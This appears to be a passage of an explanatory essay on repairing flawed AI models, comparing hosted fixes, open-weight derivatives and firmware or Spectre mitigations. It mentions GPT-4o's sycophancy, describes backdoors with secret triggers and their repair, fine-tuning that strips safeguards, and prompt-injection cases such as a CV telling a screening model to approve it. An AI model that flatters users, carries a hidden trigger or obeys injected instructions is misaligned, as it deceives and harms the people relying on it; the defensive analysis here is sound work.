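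- On 26 March, it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, was too wordy. The limits made Claude worse at coding, and Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

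The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and its successor, the model the limits were meant for.

AMD's microcode fix for the AAM instruction also had a side effect, but AMD could describe it in advance. Developers who fix a model with a prompt have to find the side effects by testing, and they may not know which tests to run.

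Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will also use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which it watches for problems. These precautions take time, which is a disadvantage when a model is already causing harm. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt on the same day it recognised the sycophancy problem, which left little time to look for side effects.

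### Research on smaller patches

A short instruction is quick to add but often weak, while retraining takes a lot of time and computing power. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a method between the two in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. They left the model's weights unchanged and put a learned prefix of 50 "virtual tokens" before every request. Virtual tokens sit where words would in a prompt, but they are lists of numbers set by training and needn't match any real words. For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, the prefix added only 0.003% more.

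The method needs a safer model to imitate. Ideally, training would find the prefix $P$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{M}(\cdot \mid [P;x])\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $M$ is the flawed model and $M'$ is the safer one. Each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far the second set is from the first. The formula gives the prefix that, on average, brings the flawed model's predictions closest to the safer model's.

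Developers often can't see the safer model's probabilities, so the researchers used its written answers. They first trained the prefix to reproduce those answers, then trained it to favour the safer model's answer over the original model's answer to the same request. The first stage alone improved safety only a little, and the second alone made the writing worse.

The group tested the method on three problems:

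| Problem | Models | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Llama-2, Llama-3, Aya-23 | The worst toxicity score among 25 answers to each prompt, and how often answers were toxic |
| Gender bias | Llama-2, Vicuna (two sizes) | Gendered wording, and gender differences in the probabilities of next words |
| Harmful requests | Mistral-7B, Gemma-9B, Llama-2-7B | Whether the model refuses |

The prefix greatly reduced toxicity and brought gender bias close to that of the model it imitated. A plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" barely helped. The prefix improved safety about as much as LoRA, a common method of efficient fine-tuning, but added only about 1/200 as many parameters.

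Some evidence suggests that the patch generalises, since prefixes trained on one set of toxic prompts also worked on a different set. The researchers also checked that the text stayed fluent, and for the toxicity patch they tested general knowledge. But fluency is a limited check for side effects, as Claude could presumably still write fluently when its length limits were making its code worse. The models the researchers tested were also much smaller than those that leading companies host.

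The prefix is a mitigation. Like a microcode update, it is a small addition that alters the behavior of an otherwise unchanged product. A developer that hosts the model can add the prefix to every request, and users cannot remove it.

Changing the weights could go further, but it can fail if the repair is too narrow. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, studied backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding poisoned examples to someone's fine-tuning data. The model then refuses harmful requests as usual unless they contain a secret trigger. If a user reports one harmful answer and the developer trains the model to refuse that request, the trigger may still work with other requests, because the developer has corrected only one result of the backdoor.

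Patcher starts from a single reported conversation and looks for the trigger. It calculates how strongly each token in the user's prompt affected the probability of the harmful answer. For token $i$, represented inside the model by a list of numbers $e_i$, the score is

$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_2$$

where $L$ is lower when the model considers the harmful answer more likely. A high score means that a small change to that token would greatly change the answer's probability. A standard sorting method then divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and Patcher treats the high-scoring ones as the trigger. In one example, the trigger was the harmless-looking phrase "Current year: 2026".

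Patcher next inserts the suspected trigger into many other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse these requests with and without the trigger. To limit side effects, it penalises changes in the model's responses to harmless prompts.

Gao and colleagues measured whether Patcher found the trigger, whether the backdoor still worked after the repair, and how well the model kept its other abilities. They report success against several kinds of backdoor, including some designed to evade the method. Patcher needs a small set of clean examples and full access to the weights. A developer that hosts models would normally have both, so it could use the method when a customer has fine-tuned a hosted model on poisoned data.

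### What retraining leaves behind

A planted backdoor is relatively easy to repair, because the developer needs to break only one link between a trigger and a behaviour. Removing something the model learned in pretraining is harder. Further training can make a model refuse questions about a dangerous subject while leaving most of the information about that subject in the model.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. To check whether a repair has only suppressed a behaviour, a developer can therefore fine-tune a private copy of the model and see how easily the behaviour returns.

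Suppression is more useful in a hosted model than in a downloaded one because users can't retrain the hosted model's weights themselves. They can still look for wording that gets past the training. In some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell, so a developer that offers such a service gives customers a way to undo a repair.

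The alternative is to leave the dangerous material out of the pretraining data and train a new model. Casper and colleagues find this more promising for keeping out knowledge of whole fields of science than for preventing simple tendencies such as toxicity. It is therefore doubtful that this would fix Grok's posts, even if xAI were willing to pay for it.

### Silent changes, pinned versions and forced migration

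Customers don't have to do anything to receive a fix to a hosted model, so they may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to describe their known limitations.

Without such notices, customers may struggle to tell a real decline from bad luck, and the developer may doubt their reports. Fortune (2026) reported that during the Claude Code problems of 2026, some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses and cancelled their subscriptions. A senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it could neither reproduce the faults nor distinguish the complaints from normal variation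 in feedback. One of the bugs had probably made some subscribers use up their usage limits too quickly, and Anthropic later reset the limits for all subscribers.

Businesses that use an API can often pin a model, which means requesting a specific version instead of the newest one. Pinning keeps the weights the same, so a company that has tested its product on one version can put off an update until it has tested the next. But the company also keeps that version's flaws, including any that the developer has fixed in a later one.

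Pinning doesn't freeze the serving software. A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have received corrupted answers, because the faults were outside the weights. The repair could also change the results slightly, and Anthropic advised some customers that they might need to readjust top-p, a setting that controls how many of the less likely tokens the model may choose from.

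Developers eventually retire pinned versions, because keeping old models available takes up servers. Users of a retired version, such as GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, have to move to another model or another company. For a business, this can mean rewriting prompts and repeating tests on a product that was working well. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code several weeks before it released Opus 4.7, because each model behaves a little differently. Its customers may have to do similar work between the release of a new model and the retirement of the old one.

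## Repairing downloaded weights and the models derived from them

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after the publisher retires that version, because the publisher has no control over the company's copy. For the same reason, the publisher can't repair that copy. It can offer a correction, but each holder decides whether to install it, and many run derivatives that the publisher doesn't know about.

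### What a publisher can still do

The most direct fix is to publish corrected weights. People who already have the model can install them if they hear about them and think the change is worth the trouble. A large model can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and a business will want to test the new version before relying on it. If the publisher replaces the files under the same name, software that fetches the model by name will get the new files at its next download, unless its owner has pinned a version. A copy on a machine that never checks for updates stays unchanged.

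Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models and so has this problem itself.

The publisher can also delete the download page, which stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, saying it had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files soon put copies back on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. The model's licence allowed this.

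Changing the licence usually achieves even less. The new terms cover later downloads, but common permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights that a publisher can't take back from people who already have a copy. Publishers also struggle to enforce licence restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

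Restrictions can also disappear as people pass a model along. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of a model to the next, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. Someone who downloads a derivative may therefore never see a condition that the first publisher attached.

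Finally, the publisher can ask websites and cloud companies to remove or replace their copies. A website such as Hugging Face can take down the original and any copies it finds, but it can't delete the ones its users have downloaded. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, and if that company installs the corrected version, all of its customers get it. A publisher with little time should probably contact the largest hosts first, although some may keep the old version for customers who have pinned it.

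### Why nobody can take a release back

Removing weights from the main websites makes them harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. More determined people can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere, so, as Özcan and colleagues note, the release of an open-weight model can't be undone.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could roll back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. One company's servers may download the same files repeatedly, so this isn't a count of new users, but even a small fraction of it would be far too many copies for OpenAI to track down.

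Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit how many requests people send, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards, investigate incidents and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, though it can still do all of it with copies on its own servers. Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models shouldn't be available to download.

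A publisher of open-weight models is also less likely to learn about a flaw. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, Anthropic could examine its own servers. Nobody can monitor all the copies of an open-weight model from one place, so its publisher depends on user reports and indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models and checking the derivatives that people post publicly.

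Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, grouped into five areas: choosing the training data, making safeguards hard to remove, testing how a model behaves after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where it goes and what it does. Only the last area is mainly about models that are already public, and it covers finding out what has happened to them. The paper mentions withdrawing and replacing dangerous models but leaves this outside its scope. Researchers seem to have put much more work into avoiding bad releases than into repairing them.

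### How derivatives inherit flaws

A fine-tuned model begins as a complete copy of its base. Fine-tuning it on legal documents doesn't target its mistakes about medicine, so those will often survive. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, changes them slightly and leaves most behaviour intact. Derived models can therefore share flaws with their base, much as AMD's newer server chips share errata with older ones.

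Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw can cause failures in many products at once. Ordinary fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the change. Toh and Jain argue that a base model's safety test results therefore don't carry over to its derivatives, and that the gap grows with each generation.

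Casper and colleagues point out that an open-weight model often passes between many people in several countries, any of whom can introduce harmful behaviour such as a backdoor. Models built on the altered version may inherit the backdoor. A correction from the original publisher wouldn't help, because the original model never had the flaw.

Even when the flaw does come from the base model, correcting the base leaves the derivatives unchanged. On an ordinary computer, many programs can share one library of code, and updating the library can fix them all. Most derivatives instead contain their own altered copy of the base weights, so someone has to build each one again. How much work this takes depends on how the maker produced the derivative:

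| Type of derivative | How to carry over a correction to the base |
|---|---|
| Quantised model | Convert the corrected weights again, which is usually quick and cheap |
| Adapter (a small file of extra weights that runs alongside an unchanged base) | Load the adapter with the corrected base and test the pair, retraining the adapter if it no longer works well |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, which requires the original data and settings |
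| Merged model | Wait for a corrected version of each flawed parent, then repeat the merge |

There is a tempting shortcut for fine-tuned models. If the derivative has the same structure as its base, its maker can work out how the publisher changed the base and make the same change to the derivative:

$$W_{\text{patched}} = W_{\text{derivative}} + (W_{\text{corrected}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Each $W$ is a full set of weights. The calculation needs no training data and very little computing power. But a model's behaviour isn't a simple sum of its weights, so two changes that work well separately can interfere with each other. The maker would have to test the patched model for both the original flaw and any new ones.

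It is also unclear who should do this work. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats someone who modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hobbyist who uploads a quantised copy would presumably fall well short of that threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility as unsettled even when someone has modified a model for harmful purposes.

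### Tracing a derivative to its base

A publisher has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. The simplest way is to read their model cards, which describe a model's uses, performance and risks and may name the base model. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, which leaves more than 600,000 without one. Half the cards were shorter than about 240 words. Cards also tend to get shorter, and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, with each generation of derivatives.

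Hugging Face listings can also carry tags that link a derivative to its parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these to draw family trees. The trees probably miss many derivatives, including those uploaded without a tag, which look unrelated to their parents, and all those that companies keep private.

Comparing the weights can reveal a relationship the maker hasn't declared. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative remains much closer to its base than to a model trained from scratch. It can be harder to tell which of two related models came first. Laufer and colleagues cite evidence that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights, which might help.

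A publisher can also prepare to trace derivatives by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern, in the weights before release. Ideally, the publisher can still detect it after someone has modified the model. Another kind of mark, a fingerprint, can be a distinctive answer to a secret prompt. It could identify a derivative inside an app even if the publisher can't see the app's weights.

Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both lineage inference and weight watermarks with some effort. This is a serious weakness for catching misuse of a model, but it matters less for repair, because a maker who would welcome the correction has no reason to hide where the model came from. Abandoned derivatives may be a bigger problem, since a publisher can identify one and still find nobody willing to rebuild it.

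### How large model families get

One of the families that Laufer and colleagues traced began with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The family had 147 members across five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and one had many more than the other.

This shape is fairly encouraging for repair. The makers of the 13 quantised versions could replace them with little work. If the maker of the fine-tuned model with more derivatives also rebuilt it, a large part of the family would have a corrected parent to build on. But the makers of models further down would still have to rebuild theirs in turn, and a single inactive maker near the top could delay the repair of a whole branch.

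The ten largest families in the study grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A publisher that finds a flaw early could therefore release a corrected version before most of the derivatives exist. If it finds the flaw later, it would have to persuade many people to redo finished work.

Laufer and colleagues also compared related models by their licences, languages, tasks and other listed traits. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. The study doesn't show whether flaws follow the same pattern, because it compared the models' descriptions and not their behaviour.

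A count of models can also exaggerate the importance of long chains, since some derivatives have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, counted downloads instead and found that about 7% went to models that had been modified at least twice. That share is small, but on a site as busy as Hugging Face it is still a great many copies.

There don't seem to be any public figures for the share of users, or of derivatives, that move to a corrected version of an open-weight model. The nearest evidence concerns new models in general. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Many people therefore adopt new models quickly. But they may be starting new projects while their old ones keep running on old weights, and a more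 capable model attracts people more than a correction to the one they have.

Hugging Face could probably measure part of this by comparing downloads of the old and new versions and checking which version new derivatives list as their parent, but it wouldn't know which copies people were running.

### A firmware fix that has to pass through many vendors

Computer firmware has a similar problem that is much better documented publicly. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the software that starts a modern computer. In October 2026, TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, disclosed a critical flaw in the part that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. An attacker who could reach a server while it was starting this way might be able to run code before the operating system loaded.

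Some early reports of a 16-year-old flaw and the December reports of an 18-year-old one describe the same flaw. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that the two companies traced the faulty calculation back to 2008.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, using a system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing it to the EDK II project. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), which draws on The Hacker News, reports that the project added the fix on 15 October. The server maker HPE lists corrected firmware dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks later.

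That delay is only part of the time a fix takes to reach servers. Firmware suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix use EDK II code, according to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026). A fix may have to go from TianoCore to one of these suppliers, and then to the server's maker, which prepares a release for each model, before owners can install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

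EDK II also has derivatives. Harper (2026) notes in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that the flaw affected Project Mu, Microsoft's modified version of the code. As with a fine-tuned model, correcting the original did not automatically correct Microsoft's version.

An earlier EDK II flaw gives some idea of how long a single vendor can take to release a fix. Red Hat's *Bug 2420637 (CVE-2025-2296)* (2025) shows that the company, which sells a version of Linux, logged the flaw on 9 December 2025. On 19 May 2026, 161 days later, it released *RHSA-2026:18465* (2026), an update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 that appears to fix the same flaw. Red Hat may have fixed other products sooner.

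A fix can also stall at the first step. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were probably too recent for projects to have acted on them, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But many projects lack people to do the work. The Hacker News reports that the EDK II package containing the network flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, even though researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024.

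Firmware vendors still have several advantages over the publisher of a model, including that they are relatively few and someone has a list of them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, notifies vendors and publishes their replies. In a note on a different UEFI flaw, Sarvepalli (2026) records that the centre notified AMI on 8 April 2026 and that AMI confirmed the next day that the flaw affected its products. Nobody has a comparable list of everyone who has fine-tuned a popular model.

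Programmers can also backport a fix, which means adapting it to older versions of the same code. The Anthropic model produced backported patches for the network flaw along with its main fix. An engineer can read the code to see whether an old version contains the faulty calculation and whether the patch has replaced it. Adding a correction to a derivative's weights is much less certain to work, because nobody can read the new weights and confirm that the flaw is gone.

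The last advantage is that firmware can block programs its makers no longer trust. UEFI computers keep a list of revoked programs, the DBX. In another note, Sarvepalli (2026) advises administrators to update this list so that vulnerable programs can no longer run during startup. This works because the firmware checks each program before running it. But the holder of downloaded weights controls the software that runs them, and can choose software that doesn't check.

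### How partial adoption adds up

Losses at each step multiply, so a correction can fail to reach most copies even if a fair number of people cooperate. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose people are running a million copies of a flawed model and its derivatives: 500,000 of the publisher's original, 400,000 of direct derivatives, and 100,000 of derivatives of those derivatives. The publisher releases a corrected version of the original. Whenever a model has a corrected version, half its users install it, and the makers of 30% of the models built directly on it rebuild theirs from the corrected version.

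| What people are running | Copies | Share with a corrected version available | Share that users then install | Copies fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500,000 | 100% | 50% | 250,000 |
| Direct derivatives | 400,000 | 30% | 50% | 60,000 |
| Derivatives of derivatives | 100,000 | 9% | 50% | 4,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | 314,500 |

Only about 31% of the copies end up fixed. The same calculation works for longer chains. If $n_k$ is the share of copies that are $k$ steps away from the original, $r$ is the share of derivatives that makers rebuild at each step, and $u$ is the share of users who install what is available, then the total share fixed is

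$$F = u \sum_{k} n_k r^k$$

If makers rebuilt 60% of derivatives instead of 30%, the share of copies corrected would rise to about 39%. It would rise further, to about 50%, if makers still rebuilt 30% but 80% of users installed the available correction, because users have to act at every level and makers only at some. Even if every user installed every available correction, about 37% of copies would still have the flaw, because they are copies of derivatives that nobody had rebuilt.

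Firmware vendors would probably do better than the makers in this example because they have customers and contracts. A server maker that ignores a critical flaw can be in serious trouble with its customers, unlike a typical hobbyist. If 90% of derivatives were rebuilt at each step and half the users installed them, the total would be about 47%.

The example assumes that the correction survives every rebuild and that the number of copies is fixed. The result could be worse if fine-tuning brings the flaw back or people are still making new copies from the old weights. The example also counts a copy on a laptop the same as a copy that a cloud company runs for thousands of customers. If the largest hosts install the correction promptly, the share of people it protects could be much higher than the share of copies it fixes.

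### What holders can do without the publisher

So far, the holder's independence has been an obstacle to repair, but it can also make repair easier. It is also one of the main reasons people choose open weights.

A company that uses a hosted model has to report a flaw and wait for a fix, but one that has downloaded the weights can study the fault directly, fine-tune the model on examples of the correct behaviour, and deploy the result once it passes the company's own tests. It can fix problems that matter to very few others, such as bad translations into a language the publisher has neglected. If the licence allows, it can then publish the corrected model for anyone to use.

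Open weights also let more people look for flaws. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights, which an ordinary API doesn't give. Bengio and colleagues agree that having more researchers makes the discovery of a harmful flaw more likely, but not certain. The EDK II flaw, for example, sat in public code for 18 years.

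People who have downloaded a model's weights can also keep a version that works. Nobody can change their model overnight, as happened with Grok, or take it away, as happened to users who preferred GPT-4o. They can keep using it if the publisher goes out of business or loses interest. A hospital that has spent months testing one version may reasonably prefer its known faults to the unknown faults of a replacement. In the example above, that hospital would count as having failed to adopt the correction, even if it had already dealt with the flaw another way.

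These freedoms most benefit people with the skills and equipment to use them. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A small business may be no more able to repair such a model than to repair a processor. It has to rely on the publisher or a stranger's derivative, and may struggle to judge whether the derivative is any better.

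Whether holders install a correction also depends on who the flaw harms. If a model writes faulty code or translates badly, its holder has good reason to install a correction, and poor adoption is mostly due to lack of publicity or the effort involved. If the flaw is that the model helps people do harm, the holders who most need the correction are the least likely to want it. They can keep the old version or remove its safeguards by further training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned for this purpose have already been published. Even a perfect correction that reached every well-meaning user could therefore barely reduce that kind of harm.

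## Limiting the harm from a flaw that stays

Some flaws have no fix. They may be in code that nobody can rewrite, or they may come from the same feature that makes the product fast or useful. The maker can only make such a flaw harder to exploit, reduce what an attacker gains from it, and watch for attacks. Chip makers have done this since 2018 for a family of flaws that began with Spectre and Meltdown. AI developers now do it for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it was only supposed to read.

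### How a discarded guess can leak a secret

Modern processors save time through speculative execution. When a program could continue in either of two ways, the processor predicts the more likely one and starts running it before the correct path is determined. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

The program then behaves as if the wrong guess had never happened, but the discarded work can leave traces. For example, it may have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Another program can't read that data directly, but it may infer something about it by timing its own operations. If the discarded work involved a password, the timing can reveal it a little at a time. Xiong and Szefer (2021), in *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks and Their Mitigations*, trace the problem to basic features that make processors fast,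 so designers can't simply remove them.

Spectre and Meltdown became public in January 2018, after a long embargo. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes how they differ. Meltdown affects processors that act too late on a failed permission check, which lets a program briefly work with data it isn't allowed to read. In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that the processor briefly runs a program in a way the program's author never intended.

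A designer can remove Meltdown from a new chip by making the permission check take effect sooner. Spectre is much harder to remove because it exploits prediction, and a processor without prediction would be far slower. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) concludes that Meltdown-type flaws have proved tractable, while Spectre-type flaws have been much more resistant to countermeasures.

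### Where the defences sit and what they cost

Chip makers couldn't protect existing processors alone. They needed changes to operating systems, compilers and microcode, and later added defences to new silicon.

| Layer | Typical defence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Hide the memory of the kernel (the core of the operating system) while ordinary programs run, which blocks Meltdown | Extra work whenever a program calls the kernel |
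| Compiler | Replace risky jumps, or insert barriers that make the processor wait, to block some forms of Spectre | Slower code, and only recompiled programs benefit |
| Microcode | Add controls that restrict or clear the processor's predictions | The operating system has to use the new controls |
| Later silicon | Stop forbidden data from reaching later steps, and keep different programs' predictions apart | Only buyers of new chips benefit |

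*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cites benchmarks in which the defences that Linux switched on by default that year slowed Intel processors by 7 to 16% and AMD processors by 3 to 4%. Barriers that force the processor to wait caused especially large slowdowns where programmers used them widely. According to the paper, the default defences were probably sufficient for most users, who faced a low risk of attack.

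New chips recovered some of the lost speed. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that hardware fixes had cut the slowdown tenfold for programs that use the operating system heavily. The slowdown for JavaScript, the language of most interactive web pages, had stayed about the same. Browsers run code from untrusted websites, so they presumably still needed software defences against flaws that the new chips hadn't fixed.

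More recent fixes have slowed processors less, though they add to the fixes already in place. In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich disclosed another Spectre-type flaw, which affected Intel processors from the later ninth-generation chips onwards. According to their measurements, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, Intel's microcode update slowed one type of chip by up to 2.7%, and possible software alternatives caused slowdowns of 1.6% to 8.3%, depending on the processor. Randal warns that if this continues, each generation of hardware will carry more slowdowns and still be open to the next variant.

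### Why new variants kept appearing

Many defences against Spectre wipe or isolate the processor's predictions before sensitive code runs, which should remove anything an attacker has planted. *TONTOU*, an August 2026 paper by Trujillo and Yan, showed that these defences wrongly assume the predictions stay clean until the processor uses them. There is always a gap between wiping a prediction and using it, and anything that runs in that gap can contaminate the predictions again.

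On the AMD chips that two researchers tested, the gap was only two instructions, which normally take some tens of nanoseconds to run. They still exploited it, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. On an AMD system running a current version of Linux, they read protected memory at about five bytes per second, which was enough to copy the scrambled form of the administrator's password in half of their attempts.

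AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) links the problem to how Linux implements one defence, and AMD released a patch through operating system updates. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to cases its guidance already covers and offers no new mitigation. Intel said it had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. The researchers got past two protections on Intel chips but built their full attack only for AMD, so the accounts do not conflict.

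The defence is also hard to repair. Trujillo and Yan suggest wiping the predictions a second time, which looks workable on AMD chips but might make the attack more reliable on some Intel chips. Closing the gap completely would probably slow the processor too much.

Other variants followed within weeks. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a September attack on compilers that translate code while it runs, such as those web browsers use for JavaScript. In November, after three flaws were found in AMD's EPYC 9005 chips, Google Cloud told customers to patch their operating systems and then fully stop and restart their virtual machines, according to *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026).

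Researchers have also found Spectre vulnerabilities in processors that use RISC-V, an open design standard. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) notes that the software defences for older types of processor don't transfer directly, so RISC-V chips need new ones.

Counting research papers would exaggerate the problem, because some describe better ways to find known weaknesses. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026), for example, says that one report the company received built mainly on the original Spectre and needed no new defence. AMD has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is real.

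### A boot ROM flaw that lasts as long as the device

A manufacturer can send out new defences against Spectre, but it has fewer options when the flaw is in a boot ROM, which no update can change.

In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed a flaw of this kind in Apple's A12 and A13 chips and two related Apple Watch chips. Affected devices include the iPhone XS, the iPhone 11 and the HomePod mini speaker. An attacker can use the flaw to take control of a device as it starts up. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that the affected devices will always have the flaw.

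To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs the device in hand and some special equipment, so nobody can do it over the internet. The main danger is to phones that someone has stolen, seized or found unattended.

Apple's chips also contain the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys and limits passcode guesses. The flaw doesn't directly compromise it, so control of the main processor doesn't automatically give an attacker the owner's data. But Paradigm Shift warned that that level of control could enable wider attacks.

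Replacing the device is the most effective protection, since the A14 and later chips don't have the flaw. But an owner may see little reason to replace a phone that still works and gets updates. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* points out that the iPhone 11 will receive Apple's next major software release. Those updates will fix other flaws, and people might assume from them that the phone has no serious flaws left.

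The advice therefore depends on the owner. Someone who mostly keeps an old iPhone at home can reasonably go on using it. A journalist who may have to hand over a phone at a border has a much stronger reason to buy a new one.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Language models have a flaw that may be just as hard to remove. A model receives its system prompt, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next. Markers can label the parts, and training can teach the model to give some parts more weight, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat a document only as information, not as instructions.

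Prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, even when they come from someone other than its user. Suppose a company asks a model to judge whether job applicants meet its requirements, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow that sentence as though the company had written it. The applicant only has to get the text to the model, which doesn't require access to the company's computers.

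David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved this problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current models have no such separation, so it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection in the same way.

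David C suggests treating a model as "inherently confusable". The term comes from "confused deputy", an older name for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Designers should assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and limit the resulting harm. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which has an agent that can read pages and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company still expects to reduce the risk substantially by finding new attacks before criminals do.

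### The layers around a model

No single defence is reliable enough, so developers combine several. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares it to the way nuclear plants add monitoring and emergency plans to reliable equipment.

Training is usually the innermost layer of defense. OpenAI trained one model to invent prompt injections, then trained the Atlas agent to resist the successful ones. In one test, the attacking model wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. This method can find weaknesses before outsiders do, partly because the attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning.

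AI agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the success rates that developers published for prompt injection attacks had been falling, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

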